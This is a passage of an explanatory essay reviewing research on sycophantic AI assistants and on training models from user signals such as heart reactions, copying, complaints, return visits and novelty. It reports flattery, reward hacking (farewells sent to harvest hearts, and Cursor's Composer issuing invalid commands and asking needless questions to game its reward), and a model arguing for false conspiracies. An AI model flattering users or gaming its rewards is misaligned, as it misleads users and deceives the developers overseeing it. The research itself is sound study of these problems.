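A fifth assistant was told to make users feel intelligent and correct, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. People who saw disconfirming examples did somewhat better than those who saw confirming ones, but the difference could have been due to chance. People who saw random examples found the rule about twice as often as those who saw disconfirming ones. This may be because a disconfirming example such as 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but still fits "even numbers in increasing order", while a random sequence such as 40-8-22 would rule out both.

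Most people in the random group still had the wrong rule at the end, so they were right to become less confident. More of them also left before giving a final confidence rating, which makes the measured drop in their confidence less certain. Nobody had anything at stake in the puzzle, unlike someone asking an assistant about a marriage or a business.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of challenging users on personal questions over three weeks. They recruited 1,400 American adults, representative of the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. They asked those with an assistant to hold 12 conversations about unwise things they had done or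 were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

All three assistants used the same GPT-4o model. The sycophantic one supported users' views, and the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides. The challenging one questioned users' views, pointed out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning, and offered counterarguments.

People with the sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. The gap between the two was slightly smaller than in the neutral group, by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale. People in the sycophantic group were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people.

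The trial gives less support to the idea that hearing their views echoed makes ordinary users steadily more certain. Participants with the sycophantic assistant were no more certain of their views than those with the neutral one, and certainty did not rise over the three weeks. Sycophancy also had no measurable effect on intellectual humility. But participants chose a topic for each conversation, and the assistant remembered nothing between conversations, so the trial did not test what happens when an assistant agrees with the same belief for weeks.

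The challenging assistant left people less certain than the sycophantic one did, but they also felt less understood by it, found it less helpful and were less inclined to act on its advice. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

People also handed personal judgments to the challenging assistant about as often as to the sycophantic one, by asking it to interpret a situation, judge someone's behaviour, make a decision or write their words for them. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) later analysed 95,405 messages from 1,015 of the trial's participants and found that such requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic assistant, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one, which the researchers call "balanced".

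The difference is only about one message in a hundred, but it is statistically significant, and random assignment means the assistants' behaviour probably caused it. People increasingly asked the sycophantic assistant to interpret situations and the challenging one to judge behaviour. Such requests rose significantly over time only in the sycophantic group, but the trends in the three groups did not clearly differ. The analysis measured how often people asked for a verdict, so it does not show whether being challenged made their beliefs more accurate.

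An assistant that objects to everything can mislead a user, just as one that agrees with everything can. If the plant seller halves the odds after each objection, three objections reduce the seller's confidence from 60% to 16%, even if the assistant would have objected to any plan. Agreement and objection are informative only if the assistant agrees more often with true claims than with false ones. A new training signal would have to reward that difference to break the loop within a conversation. Developers can't get that signal by asking users whether they agree, since a user with a false belief will approve of the wrong answers.

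### Approval across training rounds

OpenAI gave users' approval more weight in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which may have been one turn of the second loop. The loop continues only if each new model starts from the previous one's behavior or is trained on feedback from people the previous one influenced.

Shapira and colleagues' formula shows how the effect could build up. Training multiplies a model's odds of agreeing with a false belief by *A*/*C*, just as an echo multiplies the odds in the plant seller's mind. Suppose the first model agrees 20% of the time and *A*/*C* is always 1.5. If the developer trains each new model from the previous one, agreement rises to 27%, then 36%, then 46%. If the developer instead trains each new model from the original and the feedback stays the same, agreement stays at 27%.

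Roe, Sanderson and colleagues found a similar pattern in small models in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). They gave a model a trait, trained a new model on its answers, and repeated the process. Traits such as sycophancy mostly stayed the same or faded when each new model only imitated its predecessor's answers.

Preference training had a different effect. The researchers used DPO and always marked the latest model's answers as better than the original model's. When they trained each model from the previous one, traits such as superstitious optimism often grew from round to round, sometimes to an extreme. When they started each round from the original model, the traits mostly did not grow, and in the one set-up where they did, growth stopped after the second round.

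These results suggest that developers could weaken this loop by restarting from an earlier model, without new feedback from users. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers left sycophancy out of their DPO tests and assumed that users always prefer the newest model's answers. Real users might stop preferring those answers once a trait became irritating. The models' sentences also became very short as the traits grew stronger.

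Restarting would not help if the users had changed. Cheng and colleagues suggest that when assistants give verdicts, users learn to ask for more of them, and the users' approval then becomes training data. They found support for the first step in the trial's logs but did not test the second. To break this loop, a new training signal would have to avoid rewarding agreement for its own sake and use judgments that the previous model could not have influenced.

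### Shared beliefs across a population

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that the same feedback could lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs. The paper calls this lock-in because people would then find the beliefs hard to change, even after seeing opposing evidence.

In one mathematical model, an assistant and its users all try to estimate the same unknown number. Everyone takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement in each round. Users tell the assistant their current estimate and how sure they are, and the assistant combines these reports and announces the result. Each user combines the announcement with their own measurements and reports again.

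Users and the assistant count the same evidence repeatedly. Users treat the assistant's announcement as independent evidence, although it already reflects what they told the assistant. The assistant makes the same mistake with their reports, which already reflect its last announcement.

Whether this does lasting damage depends on trust. Let *λ*₁ be the weight that the assistant gives to each user's report and *λ*₂ the weight that each user gives to the announcement, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own estimate. With *N* participants, including the assistant, confidence that travels from the users to the assistant and back is multiplied by

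(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂

If this product is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is above 1, confidence from echoes grows exponentially while new measurements add only a fixed amount each round, so the group never corrects its early errors. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 push the product over 1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. In simulations, groups reached the truth when the product was 0.9 and settled on a false value every time it was 1.1.

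This condition may be harder to meet in a large population than it looks because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people may give an opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group. The theorem shows that the final estimate is wrong, but not by how much. If the early errors are random, many cancel out in a large group and the estimate could be close to the truth. Lock-in would be more dangerous if the early evidence misled everyone in the same direction.

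The researchers also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people and an expert they consulted. The people didn't know that the expert only summarized their own opinions. They discussed four topics from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, including whether population decline would benefit future generations. After repeated consultations, the group converged on a view near one end of the scale on all four topics. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence, so real people might behave differently.

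They looked for lock-in among real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They used language models to extract the concepts in each conversation and pick out those related to morality, politics or religion. They then arranged the concepts in a tree, with similar ones on nearby branches, and measured how far apart the concepts in users' messages were, on a scale from 0 (all identical) to 1 (all unrelated).

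Over the year, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers then checked whether the trend turned downward when the website switched to a new version of a model, since developers may train new versions on more recent human data. On their main measure, it did after all three switches they could study. They also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for differences between people and for changes over time. Among these users, diversity fell after new versions on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The fall on the main measure narrowly missed significance.

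This is weak evidence for a loop. Nobody assigned users to versions at random, and people may have brought different tasks to a new model. The researchers say they are not certain why diversity fell. A loop also requires new versions to learn from users whom earlier versions influenced, and the researchers did not show that this happened. And people could discuss a narrower range of concepts without believing anything false.

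Adapting an assistant to each user might weaken the population loop by keeping people's views more varied, but strengthen the loop within conversations. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models how people's writing changes when they use an assistant that learns from them. In the model, writing styles ended up most alike when everyone shared one assistant that kept learning from the group, and stayed most varied when each person's assistant learned partly from that person. Qiu and colleagues argue, however, that personalization only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

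A new signal can break the population loop only if it brings in evidence that did not come from the assistant. Asking users a better question is not enough if the assistant has already shaped their answers. Test questions with known answers would help, as would the plant seller's financial accounts after a year of trading. But a developer can compare results only if people have tried different things, so some feedback would have to come from plant sellers who did not follow the assistant's advice.

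## Can what users do replace how they rate?

Developers can record whether a user reacted with an emoji, rephrased the question, corrected the answer, kept talking or came back the next day. This gives them far more data than ratings do, and users don't have to answer any questions. But most of these signals still measure whether people were pleased. Developers who optimized for them got needless goodbyes, provocation and, in one case at OpenAI, flattery. Users' corrections are the most informative of these signals, but developers have to check whether the user was right.

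One way to judge a signal is by whether it separates users whom the assistant rightly contradicted from those it wrongly contradicted. The plant seller was rightly contradicted, because each new subscriber would lose the business $20. Suppose a second seller has the same plan, except that each box costs $16 to fill and post. Each subscriber then brings in $140 over ten months after box costs and takes $60 to win, for a profit of $80. The assistant misreads the box cost as $26 and warns of the same $20 loss. Both sellers believe in their plans and dislike the answer. Training on a signal that scores the two warnings alike can't teach the assistant when to contradict people.

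### Love reactions

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to get more of these "Love Reactions". They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week, a link that was weaker for thumbs-up ratings.

Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers collected a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model called P[Love] to estimate the chance that a response would get a heart. They then used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Each version's average score correlated closely (0.95) with the change in hearts it had produced in live tests.

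Next, they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of rewards. Helpfulness, based on paid annotators' comparisons, always had a weight of 0.7, and safety 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the three versions and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million responses | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Responses containing "bye" |
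|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28% with the higher one. The larger gain amounts to 280 extra hearts per million responses, and it came with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score.

The farewells were a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. With the highest weight on hearts, the model sometimes kept saying goodbye to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness, but they left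 this for future work.

P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals. The most visible change in the trained models was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A heart is a satisfaction rating given through a different button, although Han and colleagues call it an implicit signal. Neither plant seller would give the warning a heart, so both warnings would be labeled 0 in the training data.

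### Copying, silence and conversation length

Copying an answer into a document is less like a rating, because the user does it for their own purposes. It is harder to interpret when a user doesn't copy. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that users copy an answer only if they liked it and were inclined to act on it. People often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy casual chat, however much they enjoyed it.

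Suppose users like 60% of factual answers and 60% of chat replies. They copy 80% of the factual answers they like, but only 5% of the chat replies they like, and they copy nothing they dislike. Among the responses they don't copy, they like 23% of the factual answers and 59% of the chat replies. A developer who treated every uncopied response as a failure would therefore mislabel most of the chat replies.

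For each answer, Wang and colleagues' method estimates how likely the user was to like it and how likely they were to copy it if they did, then weights the uncopied answers accordingly. This removes the bias if both estimates are right. But the copying rate gives only the product of the two probabilities, so a low rate could mean that users disliked the answers or that they had no reason to copy them. Wang and colleagues tested the method by simulating copying from existing ratings, so they haven't shown how well it works on real behaviour. Even a perfect version would recover only whether users liked an answer, so it would still score the warning poorly because neither plant seller liked it.

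*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) tested a cruder signal from an earlier chatbot, namely whether people kept talking and how much they wrote. The researchers used conversations with BlenderBot, a social chatbot, from 2022 and early 2023 to train models that predict how a person would respond to each message. They then had the chatbot draft 20 replies at a time and kept the one with the highest predicted score. Crowdworkers compared these replies with the original chatbot's, and a language model labelled the undesirable ones.

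| What the researchers optimized for | Comparisons won minus lost, in percentage points | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply from the user | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Optimizing the chatbot to get any reply produced the most controversial messages, possibly because provocation makes people answer. Crowdworkers most liked the messages chosen to draw replies of at least 20 words, although more of those messages were unfriendly. A developer who checked only which chatbot people preferred would have missed the unfriendliness. Optimizing for joy reduced both controversy and unfriendliness, but Pang and colleagues warn that avoiding controversy could prevent serious discussion.

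Both plant sellers might reply to the warning with a long, angry message. A reward for length would then make both warnings successes, and a reward for joy would make both failures.

With an assistant, a long conversation can also mean that the user is not making progress. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, analysed about 2,100 conversations and found that users tended to be less satisfied when there were more turns or the assistant repeated itself. Their model, which used only timing and measures such as repetition and drift from the user's goal, correctly identified which conversation a user had rated higher in 68% of comparisons. A language model that read the whole transcript was correct in 70%, and the two combined were correct in 80%. These measures could help protect users' privacy, but a reward trained to predict satisfaction ratings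 would reproduce the faults in those ratings.

### Complaints and corrections

A user's next message can explain what was wrong with an answer, which a heart or a word count can't. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of the messages, users retried their request with some feedback, such as a clarification. In another 4.8%, they repeated it without new information. Only 1.25% contained praise.

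In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used such messages to train a reward model. They had a language model sort users' reactions into levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction, and dropped the ambiguous ones. This gave them 186,000 labelled answers without any paid raters. Their larger reward model performed about as well as conventional ones overall. On a hard test of whether reward models can ignore superficial style, it chose the right answer 69.7% of the time, against 62.8% for the best conventional model in the comparison.

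Peng and colleagues also provide the closest real evidence about users who were rightly contradicted. Some people had complained after the chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request, so the researchers used a language model to check whether such complaints were justified. They corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the final dataset. Without this check, the smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring justified refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

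So a few hundred misplaced complaints were enough to make the reward model penalize refusals. The complaints didn't show which refusals were correct, and finding out took a separate judgement. A similar check might help with the plant sellers, but the checking model would have to do the arithmetic and judge the answer without favouring the user.

### Rewriting answers after a complaint

Jin and colleagues used the content of complaints to produce better answers. Their method, user-guided rewrites, is part of a larger approach called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI):

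1. A language model finds messages in which the user tries again and gives feedback.
2. The assistant rewrites its earlier answer to take account of that feedback.
3. A reward model, which also sees a summary of the user's past preferences, discards rewrites that score lower than the original. Another filter removes low-quality examples.
4. The researchers use DPO to train the assistant to prefer the rewrite to the original.

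An AI judge, standing in for each user, compared answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters with ChatGPT's original ones. Training the model on answers rewritten in response to users' complaints raised its win rate from 32.5% to 52.0%. When the assistant rewrote the answers without seeing the complaints, training still raised the win rate to 46.3%, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on what the complaints said.

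Filtering mattered more. In another comparison, the method improved results by 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 without it. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the conversations, including harmful feedback and feedback that contradicted the user's earlier requests.

They also tested the method on mathematics, using simulated users who pointed to a faulty step without correcting it. The model's average score on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. This shows that an accurate complaint can be useful even without a correction. The simulated users commented only on solutions that contained errors, so the experiment didn't test what happens when users object to correct work.

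Either plant seller's next message could lead the assistant to rewrite its answer. The second seller points out that a box costs $16, and the assistant removes a false warning. The first insists that the advertising will pay for itself and asks for better wording, and the assistant may remove a true warning. Training would then favour the answer without the warning in both cases, unless the filter caught the bad arithmetic.

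### Learning directly from the next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewrite and the reward model. Their method is a form of self-distillation, in which a model serves as its own teacher:

1. The assistant answers, and the researchers record the probability it gave to each token, which is a word or part of a word.
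2. They add the user's next message to the original prompt as a hint, and calculate how probable the same model now finds each token of its old answer.
3. They train the assistant to make tokens more likely if the hint raised their probability, and less likely if the hint lowered it.

If *x* is the conversation up to the answer and *o* is the user's next message, the training signal for each token is

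log [ P(token | *x*, *o*, earlier tokens of the answer) / P(token | *x*, earlier tokens of the answer) ]

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The assistant replies "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6 before the complaint, and gives it 0.03 when the complaint is included in its input. The comma's signal is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3, so training makes it less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.5 to 0.75, its signal is about +0.4, so training can reinforce the answer while discouraging the extra words.

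Kleine Buening and colleagues call the second set of probabilities the "hindsight policy", but it reflects only the user's next message, not how any advice turned out.

Researchers trained four small models on about 50,000 exchanges from WildChat. Qwen3-8B's win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares answers. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved from 37.9% to 46.1% but did slightly worse on hard mathematics and coding questions. When a user changed the subject, the training signal was close to zero, so irrelevant messages had little effect.

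None of these benchmarks tested for sycophancy. When a simulated user disliked compliments such as "Good question", the model learned to avoid them, but a user who wanted compliments could presumably teach it to give them. The researchers show that, under idealized assumptions, their method maximizes the reward of whoever is talking to the model, so it doesn't protect against sycophancy if that person wants agreement. They acknowledge that the method can't by itself tell benign signals from adversarial ones.

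What a model learns from a mistaken user depends on how readily it already defers to users. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) that models defer to false claims because they give a user's assertion too much weight when revising an answer. Self-distillation could make that mistake persist after the conversation ends.

Suppose the model gave the word "loses" a probability of 0.8 in its warning to both plant sellers. The second seller's correction of the cost might reduce this to 0.02, for a signal of −3.7. The first seller's bare objection might reduce it to 0.4, for a signal of −0.7. Both signals are negative, so training discourages both warnings. The first seller's warning was true, and training would preserve it only if the bare objection left the probability unchanged.

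Models often fail to do this, as the pushback tests showed, and *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that empty challenges don't help them repair wrong answers either. But *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that a challenge can prompt useful self-correction if the model can write enough reasoning before it answers. In self-distillation, the model scores its old answer immediately after the complaint. Letting it first reason about whether the user is right might make the signal safer, but Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't test this.

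There is also evidence that complaints can make poor training data even when nobody is trying to mislead the model. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini replace answers that users had complained about, writing some replacements with the complaint in view and others without it. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the replacements.

With data from WildChat, using the complaints to write the training answers raised both models' scores on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but lowered them on WildBench, which contains longer and more complex requests. One model, Mistral, scored 51.7 on WildBench after training on answers written from scratch and 31.8 after training on those that used the complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to infer unstated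 wishes may follow them less closely.

Praise was unreliable too. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the chatbot for giving answers it should have refused. These findings fit those of Jin and colleagues, who also gained little from unfiltered feedback.

### Task completion and return visits

OpenAI has described a preference for signals that cover more than a single answer. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes their return as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

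Rewarding completed tasks would remove the incentive to prolong conversations, but someone has to decide what counts as completion. This is easiest in programming, where the company that makes the assistant can see whether users keep the code. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, trains its Composer agent on signals from live use. According to a summary on daily.dev, Composer's edits persisted 2.28% more often after this training, and follow-ups from dissatisfied users fell by 3.13%.

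Composer also gamed the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue them to avoid a penalty. It also learned to delay edits by asking unnecessary questions.

A programmer who wrongly rejects a correction may soon find that the program still fails, so what users do after a wrong objection can eventually differ from what they do after a right one. The plant sellers have no such quick test. If the first seller wanted only to improve the plan's wording, the warm reply completes the task and the critical one hinders it.

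Return visits give users more time to discover that an answer was bad, but they don't show why someone came back. The plant seller might return because the assistant found an expensive mistake, or because nobody else praises the plan. Someone who has learned to check the figures without help might visit less often, and a developer who rewarded return visits would count that as a failure. Both sellers might also stop visiting after the warning, one because it was wrong and the other because it was unwelcome.

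OpenAI's tests suggest that people return more often to a chatbot that flatters them. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes how the company made ChatGPT riskier for some people while trying to widen its appeal. According to The Decoder's account of the investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. In the A/B tests before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI favoured one version because its users came back more often. The reports don't give the size of the difference. A few months later, OpenAI still described returning as a sign of usefulness.

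Some users also became attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. Some protested, partly because they found its replacement cold. Their daily visits would have counted as evidence that GPT-4o was useful, and for some of them it may have been. But OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes. People who were already struggling may simply have used ChatGPT more.

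Return visits are also hard to use as a reward for individual answers. Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than hearts. If the plant seller receives 40 answers in one week and comes back the next, the company can't tell which answers led to the return. It can still compare return rates in A/B tests, but it will then select for whatever brings people back. To separate usefulness from dependence, it would also have to measure what returning users can do without the assistant.

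## Could an assistant be rewarded for telling users something new?

Asking users whether an answer told them something new would measure something other than satisfaction, because people can find something new in an answer they dislike. The plant seller might resent the warning about the $20 loss and still admit they had never compared the two figures. Rewarding novelty would also give an assistant less reason to repeat users' opinions, since users already know what they think.

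But false information can be new too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that people heard more new information from an AI arguing for a conspiracy theory than from one arguing against it. So a developer would need to check that an answer was true before rewarding it for being new. Researchers have rewarded novelty in shopping recommendations, interviews and mathematics, but nobody seems to have trained a general assistant on users' reports of whether its answers told them something new.

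### Three measures of novelty

Perceived novelty is a user's report that an answer contained something they did not know or had not considered. Text novelty is a program's estimate of how far an answer differs from earlier text, such as the user's own messages. Belief change is the difference in a user's confidence in a claim before and after reading an answer.

These measures can rank the same two answers differently. The warm reply scores well for text novelty because it names two plant fairs that the seller's plan doesn't mention. The critical reply mostly rearranges the seller's own figures, so a program might give it a low novelty score. But it could change the seller's mind about the whole business, while the names of two fairs would not.

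Even what counts as surprising depends on how one measures it. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches datasets for surprising findings. The system asks a language model many times whether a hypothesis is true, shows it the results of a test, and asks again. It counts a result as surprising if the model's average belief crosses 50%, and measures the size of the surprise by the KL divergence between the earlier and later beliefs. Of the hypotheses this search found, 67% also surprised people with science degrees. The figure was 11% when the researchers instead asked the model whether each hypothesis was surprising and searched for the ones it rated that way. This comparison tested only a language model's reports of surprise, and people's reports may be more reliable.

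A fact is also new to a user only once. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that 37.5% of the system's surprises were spurious once the model could take its earlier discoveries into account. For the same reason, a developer would have to measure users' beliefs just before each answer, or an assistant could earn the reward again by repeating something it had already told them.

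### Asking users

The most carefully tested questions come from research on recommender systems, which choose the videos, songs or products that an app shows. *The Serendiptionnaire* (Binst and Smets, 2026) presents a questionnaire about serendipity, which it defines as a chance encounter with something both refreshing and enriching. Novelty is one of several ways content can be refreshing.

Binst and Smets developed the questions in three rounds of nine interviews with people aged 18 to 69. Each person first used a familiar app, such as TikTok or Spotify, while an interviewer watched. They then filled in the questionnaire and explained aloud how they understood each question and why they chose their answer. After each round, Binst and Smets rewrote the questions that people had misread.

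Some people didn't understand the word "novel", and others took "new" to mean unusual for them. The final version asks about items that the user "had not seen before" or "did not know about yet". Binst and Smets also dropped a question about content that might have a negative impact on the user's life, because people had counted bad news, which can be worth having. The plant seller could easily count the warning too.

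A developer could adapt the questionnaire for an assistant with statements like these:

- "This answer told me something I did not know."
- "This answer raised something I had not considered."
- "This answer made me notice something in my own plan that I had missed."
- "I already knew most of what this answer said."
- "This answer was useful for the problem I was facing."
- "Something in this answer might be misleading."

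A follow-up question, "Which part was new to you?", would identify the claim that needs checking.

In the original, users respond on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A quality such as novelty counts as present if they at least "somewhat agree" with one or more positive statements about it. An experience counts as serendipitous only if it has every quality the researcher specified. A developer could likewise label an answer positive only if the user found it both new and useful. This gives a yes or no for each answer, which the developer could train on as they would a thumbs-up.

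The interviews tested only whether people understood the questions, not whether they answer accurately or whether high scores predict any later benefit. A user who reports novelty hasn't necessarily learned anything. Binst and Smets leave open whether the questionnaire suits systems other than recommenders. They advise researchers to test any adapted wording before using it, and nobody has tested the six statements above.

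A program may not be able to replace these questions. Binst and Smets cite an earlier study in which computed serendipity scores correlated only weakly, and mostly insignificantly, with users' reports of pleasant surprise.

### Novelty rewards in shopping and interviews

Xi, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Bursting Filter Bubble*, trained a language model to recommend unexpected products on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app. They considered it impractical to survey users, so they defined a serendipitous product by behaviour. It had to interest the user, as measured by a click, and be new to them, meaning that the app had shown them nothing from its narrow category during their last ten days of visits.

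The training had four steps:

1. Language models condensed each user's long history into a short profile.
2. A small model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to name the next serendipitous product by imitating real examples.
3. That model proposed several products for each user. Larger models scored them for serendipity from 1 to 6, and people judged the close cases.
4. The researchers trained the small model on the resulting pairs with IPO, a relative of DPO that was less likely to overfit.

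In a two-week live test, the share of products shown that were unfamiliar, or came from an unfamiliar brand or seller, rose from 18.3% to 24.0%. Clicks on these products rose by 29.6% and purchases of them by 27.6%, while total purchases fell by 0.7%. The comparison system already had some features meant to increase serendipity. Over four months, the researchers also compared users of their full system with a small group who had no such features. Total purchases were 0.98% higher with the full system, and 3.0% more users scrolled past 200 products.

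Preference training can evidently make recommendations less familiar at little commercial cost. But a recommended product, unlike an assistant's answer, can't be false, and a click shows only that the product looked interesting. Xi and colleagues treat longer scrolling as a sign of a better experience, which is as doubtful as treating longer conversations with an assistant that way.

De Lima and Yang (2026), in *YIELD*, rewarded novelty in conversation, but for models that interview people. They collected 2,281 transcripts of interviews, court proceedings and oral histories. A program picks out the entities in each reply, such as people, places and events, and scores the question that prompted it:

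reward = number of entities in the reply that nobody has mentioned before

Suppose an interviewer asks someone about the Peace Corps, and they reply that it sent them to Peru, where they met Maria. The question earns two points, one for Peru and one for Maria.

The Peace Corps earns no reward because the interviewer named it first. This rule stops an interviewer from earning rewards by mentioning names for the other person to repeat. Repeated entities earn nothing either, so staying on one subject isn't rewarded. De Lima and Yang acknowledge that a model could inflate the count by producing lists. As a further guard, they calculated rewards only on transcripts of real conversations, where a model can't fill the replies with names.

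Models trained with the reward resembled human interviewers about as closely as models that only imitated the transcripts, and raters gave the two similar scores. The models wrote single questions at fixed points in old transcripts, so the experiment didn't test whether real people would reveal more to them. De Lima and Yang caution that the count may not capture how valuable information is. One reply in the oral histories earned 223 points, and they attribute such outliers to very long stories.

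One of these systems recommends products and the other earns its reward from what people tell it, so neither is a general assistant. A developer could reverse the entity count by rewarding an assistant for names that the user hasn't mentioned. But the assistant would then write the text being scored, so it could earn points by listing every plant fair in the country, while the warning about the $20 loss would earn almost nothing.

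### Why novelty needs a check on truth

Belief change is harder to fake with a list, but it has a different flaw. Suppose a user is 50% sure of a claim and an answer raises this to 90%. If *p* is the user's probability for the claim before the answer and *q* is the probability afterwards, then the KL divergence gives

belief change = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The result here is 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The formula doesn't account for whether the claim is true, so a lie earns the same reward as a fact that changes the user's beliefs by the same amount.

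A logarithmic scoring rule depends on the truth. It scores users by the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever is the case, and an answer's reward is the improvement in that score. If the answer moves a user's probability for a claim from *p* to *q*, the reward is ln(*q*/*p*) if the claim is true and ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it is false. For a user who moves from 0.5 to 0.9, that gives +0.59 for a true claim and −1.61 for a false one.

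Belief change is the average of those two scores, weighted by the user's new confidence: 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37. This is the expected improvement if the new confidence is justified, so rewarding belief change assumes the assistant was right.

Suppose each of the plant sellers is 60% sure of making money, and the warning lowers this to 20%. The warning is true for the first seller but false for the second, who doesn't notice that the assistant got the cost of a box wrong.

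| Effect of the answer | Belief change | Improvement in log score |
|---|---|---|
| A user goes from 50% to 90% on a true claim | 0.37 | +0.59 |
| A user goes from 50% to 90% on a false claim | 0.37 | −1.61 |
| A true warning takes the first seller from 60% to 20% | 0.33 | +0.69 |
| A false warning takes the second seller from 60% to 20% | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| Flattery takes the first seller from 60% to 75% | 0.05 | −0.47 |

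Rewarding belief change works better here than rewarding satisfaction would. The true warning receives more than six times as much reward as flattery, because flattery only strengthens an opinion the seller already holds. But only the log score distinguishes the true warning from the false one.

The log score also discourages exaggeration. Suppose claims of a certain kind are true 70% of the time. Moving users from 50% to 90% confidence in such claims lowers the score by 0.07 on average, while moving them to 70% raises it by 0.08. The assistant scores highest when it leaves users as confident as the evidence warrants.

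Experiments with people suggest that the problem is practical. In their first study, Costello and colleagues asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed it with a version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards and was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false.

| Result | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
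|---|---|---|
| Average change in belief, on a 100-point scale | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| "Information they had not heard before", from 1 to 10 | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Quality of the arguments, from 1 to 5 | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| The AI's claims that a fact-checking model rated clearly false | 26.5% | 11.8% |

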